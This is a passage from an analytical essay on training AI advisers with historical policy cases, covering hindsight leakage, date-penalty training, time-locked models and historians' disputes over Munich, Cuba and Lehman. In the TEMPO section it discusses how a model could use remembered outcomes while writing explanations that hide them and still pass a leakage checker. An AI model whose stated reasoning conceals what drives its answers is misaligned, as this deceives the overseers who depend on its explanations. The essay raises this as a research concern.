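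That test is easy to run. After the model has given its advice, the trainer shows it the same briefing in a fresh conversation and asks which real episode it resembles, repeating this at least 20 times. Even a low rate of recognition matters in training, because the reward favours the attempts in which the model recognises the episode. In the earlier example, memory gives a forecast of 0.98, reasoning gives 0.6, and β is 10. If the model recognises the episode in 10% of its attempts before training, the idealised formula gives 35% afterwards.

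Lowering the recognition rate means removing more details from the case. Without names, the Fed's meeting of September 2008 becomes a decision by the central bank of a large economy whose interest rate is 2%. An investment bank failed yesterday, the largest insurer may fail tomorrow, and the government has just taken over two housing lenders. Any current model would probably recognise this. Leaving out the insurer and the housing lenders would help, but they were a large part of what worried the committee. Moving the case to an invented country removes the dollar's place in world finance, which was the reason for lending dollars to foreign central banks. Even changing the interest rate alters the decision, because a central bank at 5% has more room to cut before it reaches zero than one at 2%.

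Changing the facts also means the real outcome no longer applies. After the army's instructors added men to the Union side at Gettysburg, for example, they could no longer use the real battle to judge whose orders would have worked. This hardly matters in a classroom discussion, but it is a serious problem for a trainer who needs the real outcome to score a forecast.

Disguising a case should work best where many similar cases exist. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) cites financial research that masks company names in news stories so that a model can't identify the firm. Thousands of companies publish similar earnings reports, but very few governments have faced anything like the crisis of July 1914. Routine interest-rate decisions by mid-sized central banks are closer to the earnings reports. Even there, a disguised briefing leaves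 out facts that a real adviser would have known at the time, such as the country's last banking crisis and how its public reacted.

### Penalising later evidence during training

A trainer who wants to keep the names could try to delete the model's memory of the outcome. Researchers call this unlearning, and it usually means further training that makes a model less able to produce chosen facts. Zhang and Stadie (2026) argue in *TEMPO* that unlearning doesn't suit historical cases because whether a fact is forbidden depends on the decision date. A model needs to know about Lehman's bankruptcy to advise on a case dated 16 September 2008, but that knowledge would be hindsight in a case dated August 2008. A model can also reconstruct erased facts from related knowledge. If it had forgotten Lehman's bankruptcy but still knew about that autumn's bank rescues, it could work out that something had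 gone badly wrong.

TEMPO instead trains the model to choose its evidence by date. Every answer has to contain a list of factual claims with the date of each source, reasoning that cites those claims by number, and a prediction. A checking program, which relies on a second language model, corrects implausible dates and counts the claims that come from after the cutoff. The model writes a group of answers to each question, and the reward depends on the whole group:

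if any answer in the group contains a later claim: reward = e^(−0.5 × number of later claims in this answer)

if no answer in the group does: reward = accuracy of the prediction × quality of the evidence and reasoning

In the first case, accuracy does not affect the score. An answer with no later claims scores 1, an answer with one scores 0.61, and an answer with two scores 0.37. The quality terms in the second case stop the model from avoiding later claims by listing almost no evidence. Zhang and Stadie rejected a single weighted sum of accuracy and the leak penalty because differences in accuracy would outweigh the penalty, and a very accurate answer could make up for a leak.

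The rule shifts training toward accuracy as leakage falls, without a preset schedule. Suppose a group has eight answers, each with a 10% chance of containing a later claim. The chance that the whole group is clean is 0.9⁸, or 43%. Once the chance per answer falls to 1%, the chance of a clean group is 92%, and most of the training rewards accuracy. In the experiment that began with the most leakage, no group was clean at first, but more than half were by step 25 and 81% were by the end of the 211 steps.

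The experiments used two openly available Qwen models and three tasks: ranking five companies by their share returns over six months, predicting the pay of athletes who changed teams, and predicting whether the side bringing a court case would win. The table compares each model when simply told to respect the date with the same model after TEMPO training. Accuracy runs from 0 to 1, but each task measures it differently. The last column gives each model's accuracy before TEMPO training on separate questions about events after February 2026, so it could not have known the answers.

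| Task | Model | Later claims, before and after training | Accuracy, before and after training | Untrained model, unknown events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share returns | Qwen3 | 5.4% → 2.5% | 0.584 → 0.625 | 0.476 |
| Share returns | Qwen3.5 | 12.7% → 2.4% | 0.690 → 0.630 | 0.497 |
| Athletes' pay | Qwen3 | 8.1% → 3.7% | 0.607 → 0.658 | 0.454 |
| Athletes' pay | Qwen3.5 | 11.9% → 1.7% | 0.558 → 0.631 | 0.549 |
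| Court rulings | Qwen3 | 2.2% → 0.7% | 0.757 → 0.804 | 0.707 |
| Court rulings | Qwen3.5 | 2.1% → 0.6% | 0.675 → 0.741 | 0.647 |

Later claims fell in every row, and accuracy rose in five of the six. The exception, Qwen3.5 on share returns, also had the most leakage at the start, so some of its earlier accuracy probably came from the later facts it cited.

These figures cover only what the model writes down, and the tests of instructions to forget showed that memory can improve a forecast without appearing in its explanation. TEMPO's checker would pass such explanations, and the second half of the reward may even encourage them, because it rewards accuracy once no answer in a group appears to contain leakage. Zhang and Stadie prove that training reduces leakage under certain conditions, but their proof concerns the number of dated claims and can't rule out this effect.

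The share-return task gives some reason to suspect that the models remembered outcomes. A random order would score 0.5, and the trained models scored 0.63, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.25 between predicted and actual rank. That would be an impressive result for six-month returns predicted from public information. The test questions covered the start of the Covid pandemic, and a model that vaguely remembered which companies did well then could rank companies better while citing only accounts from 2019.

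Zhang and Stadie read the trained models' lead over the scores in the last column as confirmation of real forecasting. But those scores come from untrained models answering different questions, so the lead could reflect better reasoning, easier questions or hidden memory of the outcomes. Testing the trained models on the questions about unknown events would help separate these explanations. If a trained model also scored around 0.63 on new share returns, it would have learned to forecast. If it fell back to around 0.48, memory would be the likelier explanation.

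The same comparison tested two other methods that are relevant to advisers allowed to search the web. Giving Qwen3 search results filtered by date raised its share of later claims about athletes' pay from 8.1% to 18.2%, because the search still returned contract details published after the cutoff. TimeSPEC, which checks each finished answer and regenerates the parts that contain later claims, left fewer such claims than TEMPO in five of the six cases. But it often cut evidence that the argument needed. On share returns, Qwen3's reasoning cited 74% of its listed evidence with TimeSPEC and 99% with TEMPO. TimeSPEC also leaves the model itself unchanged.

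TEMPO takes fairly little training, about six hours per model and task, and it keeps the names, the dates and the whole briefing. It requires a model whose parameters the trainer can change, a cutoff date for every case and an outcome that can be scored. It would be a sensible way to remove stated hindsight from a policy adviser.

### Models that never read the ending

A time-locked model can't recall an outcome that its training text doesn't contain. ChronoGPT-Instruct, a series built by He and colleagues, has a version for each year from 1999 to 2024. *DATEDGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes another series, which starts in 2013. Two other projects go back about a century. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model trained on text from before 1931, and *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents TypewriterLM.

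| Model | Training text ends | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChronoGPT-Instruct | each year from 1999 to 2024 | about 1.5 billion | 70 billion tokens |
| DatedGPT | each year from 2013 to 2024 | 1.3 billion | about 100 billion tokens per version |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 54 billion tokens |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens |

By comparison, a chat model from 2024 with only 1.8 billion parameters learned from 2.2 trillion tokens.

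Developers first discard every document dated after the cutoff and train the model on the rest. They then teach it to answer questions. A modern outlook gets in most easily at this second stage, because present-day people or models wrote nearly all the available examples. He et al. had GPT-4.1 screen such examples and kept about 425,000 that it rated, with full confidence, as needing no knowledge from after 1999. Yan et al. and Luo et al. used a stricter rule that limits each answer to words from one source document of the right period, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "and".

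Levine and colleagues took their first examples from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and guides to letter-writing. They then used a current model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge how well talkie followed instructions, and talkie's average rating rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. They acknowledge that a modern judge makes the model's behaviour less true to its period. After this stage, a smaller, earlier version wrote its answers as numbered lists, like a web article.

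*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026), a study in which volunteers talked to talkie, gives the general rule that the time boundary must hold in the system people actually use, not only in the base model. Training on policy cases puts this boundary at risk because every reward contains information about an outcome. If a trainer rewards the 1913 model for expecting a long war in a case dated August 1914, the model learns something about that war, and a case dated July 1914 is spoiled. The trainer therefore has to work through the cases in date order, and each outcome window must end before the next decision date. One-year windows allow one batch of cases for each year of history.

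### How later text slips in

Old documents often contain newer text, such as the library stamps, catalogue notes and modern introductions in scanned books. Luo and colleagues wrote rules to remove many of these additions, but still found information in TypewriterLM about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced both facts to library records, which can date a volume of a journal or other series by the year the series began. A volume from the 1960s therefore passed the filter if its series had begun before 1913.

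The larger talkie model has learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Its smaller predecessor could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list several of his laws. This information probably came from misdated documents and later footnotes. The newest text-recognition systems read scans of old print more accurately, but Levine and colleagues found that they sometimes insert modern facts, so the team relied on older systems that make more spelling errors.

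Yan and colleagues avoid most dating errors by filtering web pages by the date a program copied them instead of their stated date of writing. A page copied in 2015 may have been written in the 1990s, but it can't report what happened in 2016. This method works only for years in which someone was archiving the web.

Developers test for leaks by asking a model about events after its cutoff, but a model can pass just because it is weak. Asked to complete a list of presidents, none of the ChronoGPT-Instruct versions named a winner from after its cutoff. But they also failed in 16 of the 83 cases where the answer predated the cutoff, and the versions from 2015 to 2024 all answered George W. Bush where the answer was Barack Obama. Luo and colleagues make the same point with 1,744 historical events. TypewriterLM's best version gave the right year and a correct account for 6.2% of the events before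 its cutoff and 0.1% of those after it. For talkie, the figures were 34.5% and 0.0%. Under a looser standard that ignores the year, talkie's answers seemed correct for 53.3% of the earlier events and 0.9% of the later ones.

The leaks appear small, but their subject matters more than their number, because the later facts known to be in talkie concern the New Deal and the Second World War, the 1930s episodes that a trainer would most want to use.

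### What a small model can do with a briefing

The time-locked models are far behind current ones at giving advice. In a standard test of answers to everyday instructions, ChronoGPT-Instruct beat the 1.8-billion-parameter chat model in only 12.6% to 16.8% of automatically judged comparisons, depending on the version. DatedGPT beat ChronoGPT-Instruct in 81% of direct comparisons, but it scored 23.7% on a four-option multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, where guessing would give 25%. A model at that level is unlikely to give useful advice on how to weigh inflation against a banking panic.

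The early cutoff only partly explains why models trained on older text perform worse. DatedGPT's 2013 version averaged 39.4 across seven tests and its 2024 version 41.8, so eleven fewer years of text made little difference. Model size and the amount of text matter more, as does the quality of the scans for old periods. Levine and colleagues found that, with the same amount of computing, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions made only 30% as much progress as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. They also trained a twin of talkie on modern web pages. The twin did better on average, but removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models performed similarly on basic language and arithmetic.

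Tests in modern English also somewhat understate the ability of models trained on old text. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a common-sense test in older English, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40%, while the score of a modern model with 4 billion parameters fell from 66% to 54%. The period language of archival papers suits a model trained on old text, but their length is a problem. TypewriterLM can take in only 8,192 tokens, perhaps a dozen typed pages, and Yakura and colleagues kept their main task short partly because talkie loses track of long conversations.

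The archives also expose the models to a narrow range of views. Nearly 98% of TypewriterLM's training text comes from books in Harvard's library, and all of it is in English. On the crisis of July 1914, such a model might answer more like a well-read American than like an adviser in Vienna or St Petersburg. It was also trained on published writing, while the decisive papers of that month were secret telegrams, which the briefing would have to supply.

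These weaknesses limit training as well as testing. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen good answers the model sometimes gives already, and a small model may almost never produce sound advice on a hard case.

### Which episodes the old models could serve

A time-locked model is useful for decisions made soon after its cutoff. Its training data includes the outcomes of earlier episodes, and it lacks too much background for much later ones. TypewriterLM suits the crisis of July 1914. Talkie could advise on Britain's departure from the gold standard in September 1931, but the American banking crisis of March 1933 would be a doubtful choice because Talkie's predecessor had knowledge of Roosevelt's laws. ChronoGPT-Instruct's 2007 version is the closest match for the Fed's September 2008 meeting, but it would need a briefing on Bear Stearns and everything else that had happened that year.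 DatedGPT's 2019 version could advise on closing borders in early 2020.

Ranke-4B, another series Luo and colleagues mention, has cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. No model in any of these series has a cutoff between 1946 and 1999, so none suits the Cuban missile crisis, the oil shocks or the 1976 swine flu decision. Copyright is one reason for the gap. Levine and colleagues chose the end of 1930 as a cutoff because American works up to that date are now in the public domain. Money is a smaller obstacle, since one version of DatedGPT took about 2,000 hours on one widely used type of AI chip. Talkie's developers estimated in April 2026 that they could collect over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original 2022 ChatGPT.

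### From a small old model to a current one

Even if training on past cases improved a time-locked model, officials would want to consult a current one. The trainer can't copy the improvement directly to the current model, because changes to one model's parameters have no counterpart in a model of a different design. Training the current model to imitate the time-locked model's advice would transfer the time-locked model's ignorance of the outcome, but also its poor reasoning.

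Habits may be easier to transfer. Suppose a trainer finds that the 1913 model forecasts better after it learns to check when each report was written. The trainer could teach that habit to a current model through worked examples, then test it on episodes after that model's cutoff. The habit might not help, since a strong model may already have it or may fail in other ways. Whether small old-text models are worth training as advisers depends largely on whether such lessons carry over, which is still unknown.

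Small models can also be used to measure how much later text changes a model's judgments. Yan and colleagues had DatedGPT judge news headlines as good or bad for a company's shares, first with versions trained only on text from before the year of the headline and then with the 2024 version. For a standard-sized increase in how favorably the model judged the news, the next day's return was higher by 0.283 percentage points with the earlier versions and by 0.330 with the later one. Further analysis confirmed that the later version's judgments contained extra information about returns. ChronoGPT showed no such gain, perhaps because it predicted returns poorly anyway. A trainer could similarly give a policy briefing to two versions and see whether the later one recommends something different.

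That difference could in principle correct a current model while it writes, an approach known as a decoding-time correction. At each word, the program would adjust the current model's probabilities using two small models, one trained on text from before the outcome and one on text that includes it:

corrected weight of a word = current model's probability × (early small model's probability ÷ late small model's probability)

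In an invented example, the current model gives "cut" a probability of 80% and "hold" 20%. The early small model gives them 30% and 70%, and the late one gives them 60% and 40%. The corrected weights are 0.8 × 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.40 for "cut" and 0.2 × 0.7 ÷ 0.4 = 0.35 for "hold". After rescaling, "cut" has a probability of 53%. The correction can only remove hindsight that the small models have learned, and they were trained on far less text than the current model. It would also remove legitimate knowledge of events between the early model's cutoff and the decision date. For a decision made in September 2008, small models with cutoffs in 2007 and 2009 would remove the collapse of Bear Stearns that March along with the crash.

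### Episodes after the model's cutoff

The last remedy uses a current model at full strength, with real names and an unaltered briefing, on an episode too recent to be in its training text. Li, Li and Zhou (2026) did this in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* with the war that began on 28 February 2026, when Israel and the United States attacked Iran. They picked 11 points in time between 27 February and 6 March. For each point, they collected news articles published before it and asked five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to analyse the situation and give probabilities. The 42 questions with checkable answers included whether Iran would try to disrupt shipping through the Strait of Hormuz and whether Britain would become directly involved. They also asked five broader questions, such as how the war might end, at every point.

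The briefings largely avoid the selection problem. The researchers took articles from 12 news outlets, sorted them newest first, cut each to 2,000 characters and stopped when the total reached 480,000. They did not summarise the articles or remove duplicates covering the same event. The number of available articles grew from 158 at the first point to 1,787 at the last, so the models had to find what mattered among repetition and conflicting reports, as officials do.

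Just before the war, the models interpreted the same news differently. GPT-5.4 gave considerable weight to reports of progress in the Geneva talks and treated the American build-up mainly as a means of pressure. Claude Sonnet 4.6's analysis was that a deployment of that size had made it very hard for the United States to back down. None of the models predicted a world war. Early on, they mostly predicted that the fighting would ease within weeks. By 6 March they were predicting a fragile pause after one or two months and no lasting settlement for much longer.

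Li and colleagues scored the probabilities as 1 minus the average gap between forecast and outcome, so a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.5. The models averaged 0.72. They did best on economic consequences, at 0.79, and worst on the war's spread and on political signals, at 0.67 each. This scoring rule would be a poor reward for training because, unlike the Brier score, it rewards exaggeration. If an event has a 70% chance, an honest forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.58, while a forecast of 100% has an expected score of 0.70. The researchers warn that confident answers can inflate the results, and they treat the scores as secondary to what the models wrote.

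The researchers can still introduce hindsight. They chose the 11 points after the events, partly by asking five people in the Middle East which moments they remembered most vividly, so every point marks something that turned out to matter. Also, one quoted answer to the questions for 28 February discusses the appointment of Mojtaba Khamenei as Iran's supreme leader, which the study's own timeline puts on 3 March. The answer may be mislabelled or based on an early rumour, or the researchers may have downloaded news pages that had been updated without a change of date. A trainer can prevent that last problem by saving each page on the day it appears.

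The models' cutoffs also leave little margin. Zhang and Stadie put the cutoff of Qwen3.5, one of the five models, at about February 2026, the month the war began.

Li and colleagues may also have marked some forecasts wrong that were only early. They finished their paper on 18 March and counted an event as not having happened if it had not happened by then. Every question had at least a week to resolve, but the models' lowest average, 0.55, came on questions from 3 March about whether more countries would join the war or send in ground forces, which are slow to settle. The 11 points also come from eight days of one war, so they are far from being 11 independent cases.

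Few such episodes exist. GPT-5.5's documented cutoff is December 2025, so a trainer working in early October 2026 has about nine months of decisions. If outcomes are measured over the year after each decision, as in the rule suggested for interest rates, no case is complete. If they are measured over three months, decisions up to early July qualify, which is about four meetings for a committee that meets eight times a year. Some of these cases will be contaminated for each new model with a later cutoff. They stay clean for the older model, but a trainer can use them only while its developer keeps that model available.

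Recent episodes also lack the published internal records that make older ones instructive. The Fed took more than five years to publish its transcripts from 2008, and governments keep intelligence reports secret for much longer. The models in the war study worked from newspapers, which gave them far less information than the officials had. Historians have not yet judged the decisions either, so a trainer can score forecasts of what followed but has no considered verdict on the choices. Because there are so few recent episodes, they are probably best used to test advisers trained in other ways.

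| Remedy | Hindsight that remains | Realism lost | Episodes available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguise | potentially all of it, whenever the model recognises the episode | names and background, and often the details that drove the decision | many routine decisions, few famous crises |
| Penalty for later evidence (TEMPO) | 0.6% to 3.7% of stated claims in tests, plus an unknown amount of unstated memory | little, since the briefing stays intact | any with a clear date and an outcome that can be scored |
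| Time-locked model | traces from misdated text, and whatever later training adds | the briefing stays intact but must be short, and the adviser is much weaker than a current model | those soon after an available cutoff, mainly 1914 to the 1940s and from 2000 on |
| Episode after the cutoff | little in the model's memory, some in the choice of questions and in updated news pages | little, apart from missing secret papers | a handful at a time, and each new model uses some up |

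## Why historians disagree about whether a choice was right

Historians have had decades to judge older decisions, but their verdicts on many famous ones conflict. This makes it harder to score an AI's advice by those verdicts instead of by outcomes. How much harder depends on what the historians disagree about.

### Four sources of dispute

To call a choice good is to claim that no other available option looked better at the time. In its simplest form, the comparison uses this formula:

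value of an option = sum over possible outcomes of (probability of the outcome under that option, given what the decision-maker knew × worth of the outcome)

Historians who accept this formula can still disagree about what the decision-maker knew, what each option would have led to, how much each outcome mattered, and which options were available. In the invented reservoir case, the minister chose badly by keeping the water despite a 30% chance of a storm. Each later row of this table changes one element and reverses that verdict. Costs are in millions.

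| Source of dispute | What a historian might claim | Expected cost of keeping the water | Expected cost of releasing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| (original figures) | | 150 | 40 |
| New evidence | A newly opened file shows that forecasters had told her 5%, not 30% | 25 | 40 |
| Rival counterfactuals | Releasing the water would have prevented only a fifth of the flood damage | 150 | 160 |
| Different aims | The farmers were so poor that their losses should count four times over | 150 | 160 |
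| Different options | The law required two weeks' notice before a release | 150 | not possible |

Documents can often settle what the minister was told and what the law allowed. They can also narrow the range of plausible counterfactuals, but seldom to one. They cannot show how much a farmer's loss should count compared with a townsman's.

Only some new evidence also bears on whether a choice was right. Suppose a minister had to decide how to protect a town below a dam. A file showing what the forecasters told her bears directly on her choice. If engineers discover years later that the dam was cracked, that changes the estimate of the town's danger, but it doesn't make her choice worse unless somebody could have found the crack at the time.

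### Munich, 1938

On 30 September 1938 the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, agreed with Hitler and the leaders of France and Italy that Germany could take the Sudetenland, the mainly German-speaking border region of Czechoslovakia. In *The stuff of tragedy in history's dark corners*, Watt (1993) describes a bargain that averted a major European war but abandoned Czechoslovakia to Hitler. German troops occupied Prague less than six months later, and Britain and France went to war over Poland in September 1939.

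The condemnation of appeasement began during the war. In July 1940, a few weeks after British troops escaped from Dunkirk, three journalists writing as "Cato" published *Guilty Men*, which argued that the troops had lacked tanks and aircraft because ministers had trusted Hitler and rearmed too slowly. Winston Churchill followed with *The Gathering Storm* in 1948. Recker (2011), in *Andrew David Stedman, Alternatives to Appeasement*, recalls that Churchill pilloried Chamberlain and his colleagues as weaklings and simple fools, but *The Gathering Storm* also makes a serious counterfactual argument. Chamberlain's defenders said that Munich had given Britain a year to rearm. Churchill replied that Germany gained more from that year than Britain and France did, because the Allies lost the Czech army, its mountain fortifications and the Skoda arms works. He also cited the German field marshal Wilhelm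 Keitel's testimony at Nuremberg that Germany would not have attacked in 1938 if the Western powers had supported Czechoslovakia.

A. J. P. Taylor challenged this account in *The Origins of the Second World War* (1961). He portrayed Hitler as an opportunist who took what others offered and had no timetable for a general war. On this view, it wasn't foolish to expect that concessions might satisfy him. Taylor also defended the Munich agreement on principle. The peacemakers of 1919 had claimed to give nations the right to govern themselves but had denied it to some three million Germans in Czechoslovakia, and he called Munich a triumph for people who had campaigned against that injustice. He later compared Czechoslovakia, which Britain betrayed, with Poland, which it went to war for. By his figures, fewer than 100,000 Czechs died in the war, compared with six and a half million Poles. Taylor's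 critics answered that he had explained away Hitler's statements about conquering territory in the east.

The government opened its records in the 1960s. Evans, in *Chamberlain and Appeasement*, describes how this, along with Britain's declining power, led historians such as David Dilks to stress how little freedom Chamberlain had. The depression had made rearmament difficult, the public was hostile to it, Britain had few allies, and dominions such as Canada and South Africa were reluctant to fight. The chiefs of staff had advised in March 1938 that Britain and its allies could not stop Germany from overrunning Czechoslovakia. Given all this, hoping for peace while rearming was arguably the realistic policy.

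R. A. C. Parker replied in *Chamberlain and Appeasement* (1993), drawing on much the same archives and on Chamberlain's letters to his sisters. He argued that after Germany annexed Austria in March 1938, Chamberlain could have won enough support at home for a close alliance with France and a wider effort to contain Germany. The main charges Evans lists are that Chamberlain was too cautious in rearming, seriously overestimated German strength and manipulated public opinion in favour of appeasement. The last charge considerably weakens the defence of Chamberlain, because a historian can't treat the public mood simply as a limit on what he could do if he had helped to create it.

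Later work has not ended the argument. According to the ECU library catalog, Andrew Stedman's *Alternatives to Appeasement* examines the other policies people proposed at the time, from pacifism to alliances, and finds that none would have kept a lasting peace. Peden, in *Churchill, Chamberlain and Appeasement*, considers how practical Churchill's alternatives were and says that historians still disagree about whether war could have been prevented. John Charmley defended Chamberlain on different grounds. According to the publisher's synopsis reproduced by Blackwell's, he argues that Chamberlain was right to pursue the chance of peace because he foresaw the long-term damage war would do to Britain. This argument might persuade someone who cares most about preserving British power, but probably not someone who cares most about the Czechs or about stopping Nazi Germany early.

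The dispute over Munich is mainly about what would have happened if Chamberlain had chosen differently, and almost as much about which options he had. Historians have to estimate whether a firm alliance would have deterred Hitler and, if not, whether a war in 1938 would have gone better than the one that began in 1939. The archives answered many factual questions about forces and official advice, but they supported first Chamberlain's defenders and later Parker's case against him. More documents might clarify how ready Germany was to fight, but they are unlikely to show how Hitler would have responded to an alliance.

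An adviser in a training case dated September 1938 couldn't have used some of the best evidence. Keitel didn't testify until 1946, so a verdict that relies on his testimony may be right about what would have happened after a different choice and still be unfair to Chamberlain.

### Cuba, 1962

In October 1962, American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missiles under construction in Cuba. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Handling of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2026) recounts that President Kennedy initially favoured air strikes, then chose a naval blockade while the Pentagon prepared an air strike in case the blockade failed. After thirteen days, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that he would withdraw the missiles. Kennedy's only public promises were to end the blockade and not to invade Cuba.

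Members of the administration wrote the first influential accounts. In 1965 Arthur Schlesinger, who had worked in Kennedy's White House, praised the president's handling of the Cuban missile crisis as "so brilliantly controlled, so matchlessly calibrated". *Thirteen Days*, a 1969 memoir by the president's brother Robert, gives the best argument for this view. An air strike would have killed Soviet soldiers and left Khrushchev little choice but to retaliate. A blockade put pressure on him, gave him time to think and let him retreat without a battle.

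Later evidence changed the account of what President Kennedy had done in the Cuban missile crisis. On 27 October, Robert Kennedy privately told the Soviet ambassador that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey within six months of the Soviet withdrawal from Cuba. The president feared a political backlash and kept the offer from the public and most of his advisers. Theodore Sorensen, who had edited *Thirteen Days* after Robert Kennedy's death, admitted in 1989 that he had cut the explicit account of this trade. By then, readers had spent twenty years treating the crisis as evidence of the value of firmness, although a bargain had helped end it.

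President Kennedy secretly recorded his advisory committee's meetings during the Cuban missile crisis, and Ernest May and Philip Zelikow published transcripts in 1997. In the discussions of 27 October, Kennedy kept returning to the idea of trading the American missiles in Turkey for the Soviet missiles in Cuba. Most of his advisers opposed the trade, but he told them that any rational person would think it fair. Sheldon Stern, a former historian at the Kennedy Library, used the recordings to show that Robert Kennedy had pressed for military action much more often than he acknowledged in his memoir.

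Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, who used Soviet archives for *One Hell of a Gamble* (1997), found that Khrushchev had already decided to withdraw the missiles from Cuba when word of Kennedy's offer to remove American missiles from Turkey reached the Soviet leadership's meeting on 28 October. If so, the concession may not have been necessary, but Kennedy couldn't have known that.

Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who had argued for an air strike, reviewed Robert Kennedy's memoir in 1969 under a headline crediting "plain dumb luck". Later evidence made luck a more plausible explanation. The Council on Foreign Relations describes a Soviet submarine that almost fired a nuclear torpedo after an American destroyer dropped depth charges on it, although the surviving witnesses disagree about how close it came. Soviet generals in Cuba shot down an American plane against Khrushchev's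 orders. Soviet troops there also had short-range nuclear weapons, which they would probably have used against an American invasion. When Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, learned of those weapons in 1992, he put the probability that an invasion would have led to nuclear war at 99%.

The peaceful end of the Cuban missile crisis provides little evidence about how dangerous Kennedy's policy was. Suppose one historian thinks the policy carried a 1% chance of nuclear war and another thinks 20%. Peace had a 99% chance on the first view and an 80% chance on the second, so the peaceful outcome favours the first by only 0.99 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.24 to 1. Sorensen recalled that Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even.

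The discovery of the short-range weapons makes the whole crisis look more dangerous, which supports the argument from luck. It also makes an invasion look far worse than Kennedy's advisers believed, so the blockade looks better by comparison. An adviser in a case dated October 1962 shouldn't lose marks for not mentioning weapons whose presence the Americans hadn't confirmed. But the adviser could reasonably have warned that commanders on the spot might fire without orders, since this risk was known before it happened.

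New evidence has changed judgments of the Cuban crisis more than judgments of Munich. It settled whether there was a trade and who argued for it, and it may eventually settle how close the submarine came to firing. Historians will probably keep disagreeing about how much credit Kennedy deserves for ending a crisis that American policy had helped create. Their answers depend on where they start the story and what they think he should have risked to remove the missiles.

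### September 2008

The Fed's September meeting followed an even more disputed decision, to let Lehman Brothers fail. The law then allowed the Fed to lend to almost any firm in an emergency, but only if the firm provided collateral good enough to satisfy the Fed. Ben Bernanke said in August 2009 that Lehman's failure was unavoidable because its collateral had fallen short of the amount it needed to borrow. Timothy Geithner of the New York Fed and Henry Paulson, the Treasury secretary, gave similar explanations. The officials also argued that Bear Stearns had found a buyer in March, but Lehman's last potential buyer had dropped out over the weekend, so a loan might only have kept a failing firm open while its customers took their money out.

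The economist Laurence Ball, in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers* (2016), concludes that this explanation is wrong in two ways. The law permitted a rescue, and concern about the law was not why the officials refused one. Ball relied heavily on records from the official inquiry into the crisis and the examiner in Lehman's bankruptcy, both of which could compel evidence and together interviewed hundreds of people. Kling, in *The Fed and Lehman*, quotes the finding that the substantial record of the officials' discussions contains no evidence that they examined whether Lehman's collateral was adequate. Ball's own explanation is that Paulson took the main role although he had no legal authority over the Fed's lending, according to passages reproduced in Niepelt's *Could the Fed have Rescued Lehman Brothers?* Ball thinks that political opposition to bailouts influenced Paulson, and that Paulson and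 the Fed's officials did not fully anticipate the damage.

It is awkward for Bernanke that he did not give the legal explanation clearly in the first weeks after the failure. In his memoir, *The Courage to Act* (2015), he says that he and Paulson had agreed to be vague because admitting that they had been unable to save Lehman might have frightened the markets further. This is plausible, but it means that historians can't take the officials' public statements from those weeks at face value. The lack of a written analysis is weaker evidence than a memo saying that a loan was lawful would be, since officials working through a weekend may have judged the collateral in conversation. Still, Ball had access to emails and sworn interviews, so its absence is harder to dismiss than it would be in an ordinary archive.

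The main dispute about Lehman's failure is which options the Fed had. More evidence could settle whether anyone examined Lehman's collateral. Whether the collateral was sufficient would be harder to settle, because much of it was property loans whose value in a panic depended partly on whether the Fed stepped in. The law also left that judgment to the Fed, and no court ever ruled on it. A trainer who writes a case about the weekend before Lehman's bankruptcy has to decide, before any scoring begins, whether to list a rescue loan as an option. Listing it accepts much of Ball's argument that the Fed could legally have made the loan, and leaving it out accepts Bernanke's argument that it could not.

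The dispute over holding the interest rate on 16 September is different, because nobody doubts that the committee could lawfully have cut it. In his memoir Bernanke called holding "certainly a mistake" in retrospect, and recalled considerable support at the meeting for waiting to see what effects Lehman's failure would have. The economist Scott Sumner argues that the mistake was visible at the time, because bond prices on the day of the meeting implied inflation of only about 1.2% a year over the next five years, far below what the committee was worrying about. This figure belongs in the information set, so his criticism doesn't depend on hindsight. However, investors were then avoiding inflation-protected bonds because they were hard to sell, which could have made expected inflation look lower than it was.

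Even if the committee should have cut rates, a quarter-point cut might have made very little difference, since the much larger cuts of the next three months did not stop the recession from deepening. Defenders of an early cut answer that it would have signalled that the committee was ready to do more. They disagree mostly about what would have happened after a cut, and more documents are unlikely to settle that. Bernanke's admission is good evidence of what he came to believe, but he wrote it knowing how the crisis developed.

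### How often experts agree

Surveys give a better idea of how often historians disagree than famous controversies do, because those are famous partly for being controversial. In late 2023, the Council on Foreign Relations used *The Survey* to ask members of the leading society of historians of American foreign relations to choose, from a list of 120 decisions, the ten that had done most to advance the country's "national interests and values" and the ten that had done most to harm them. The survey was completed by 360 members.

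At first glance, the results suggest almost total disagreement. At least one historian put 111 of the decisions among the ten best, and at least one put 101 among the ten worst, so at least 92 appeared on both kinds of list. But a single vote is a low bar. The figures in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Survey Results* (2026) and its *Worst Decisions Results* (2026) show that for many well-regarded decisions, hardly anyone took the opposite view:

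| Decision | Historians who put it among the ten best | Historians who put it among the ten worst |
|---|---|---|
| Marshall Plan, 1948 | 90.4% | 0% |
| Creation of NATO, 1949 | 59.1% | 0.6% |
| Louisiana Purchase, 1803 | 54.0% | 2.6% |
| Handling of the Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | 25.6% | 1.6% |
| Monroe Doctrine, 1823 | 25.2% | 3.2% |

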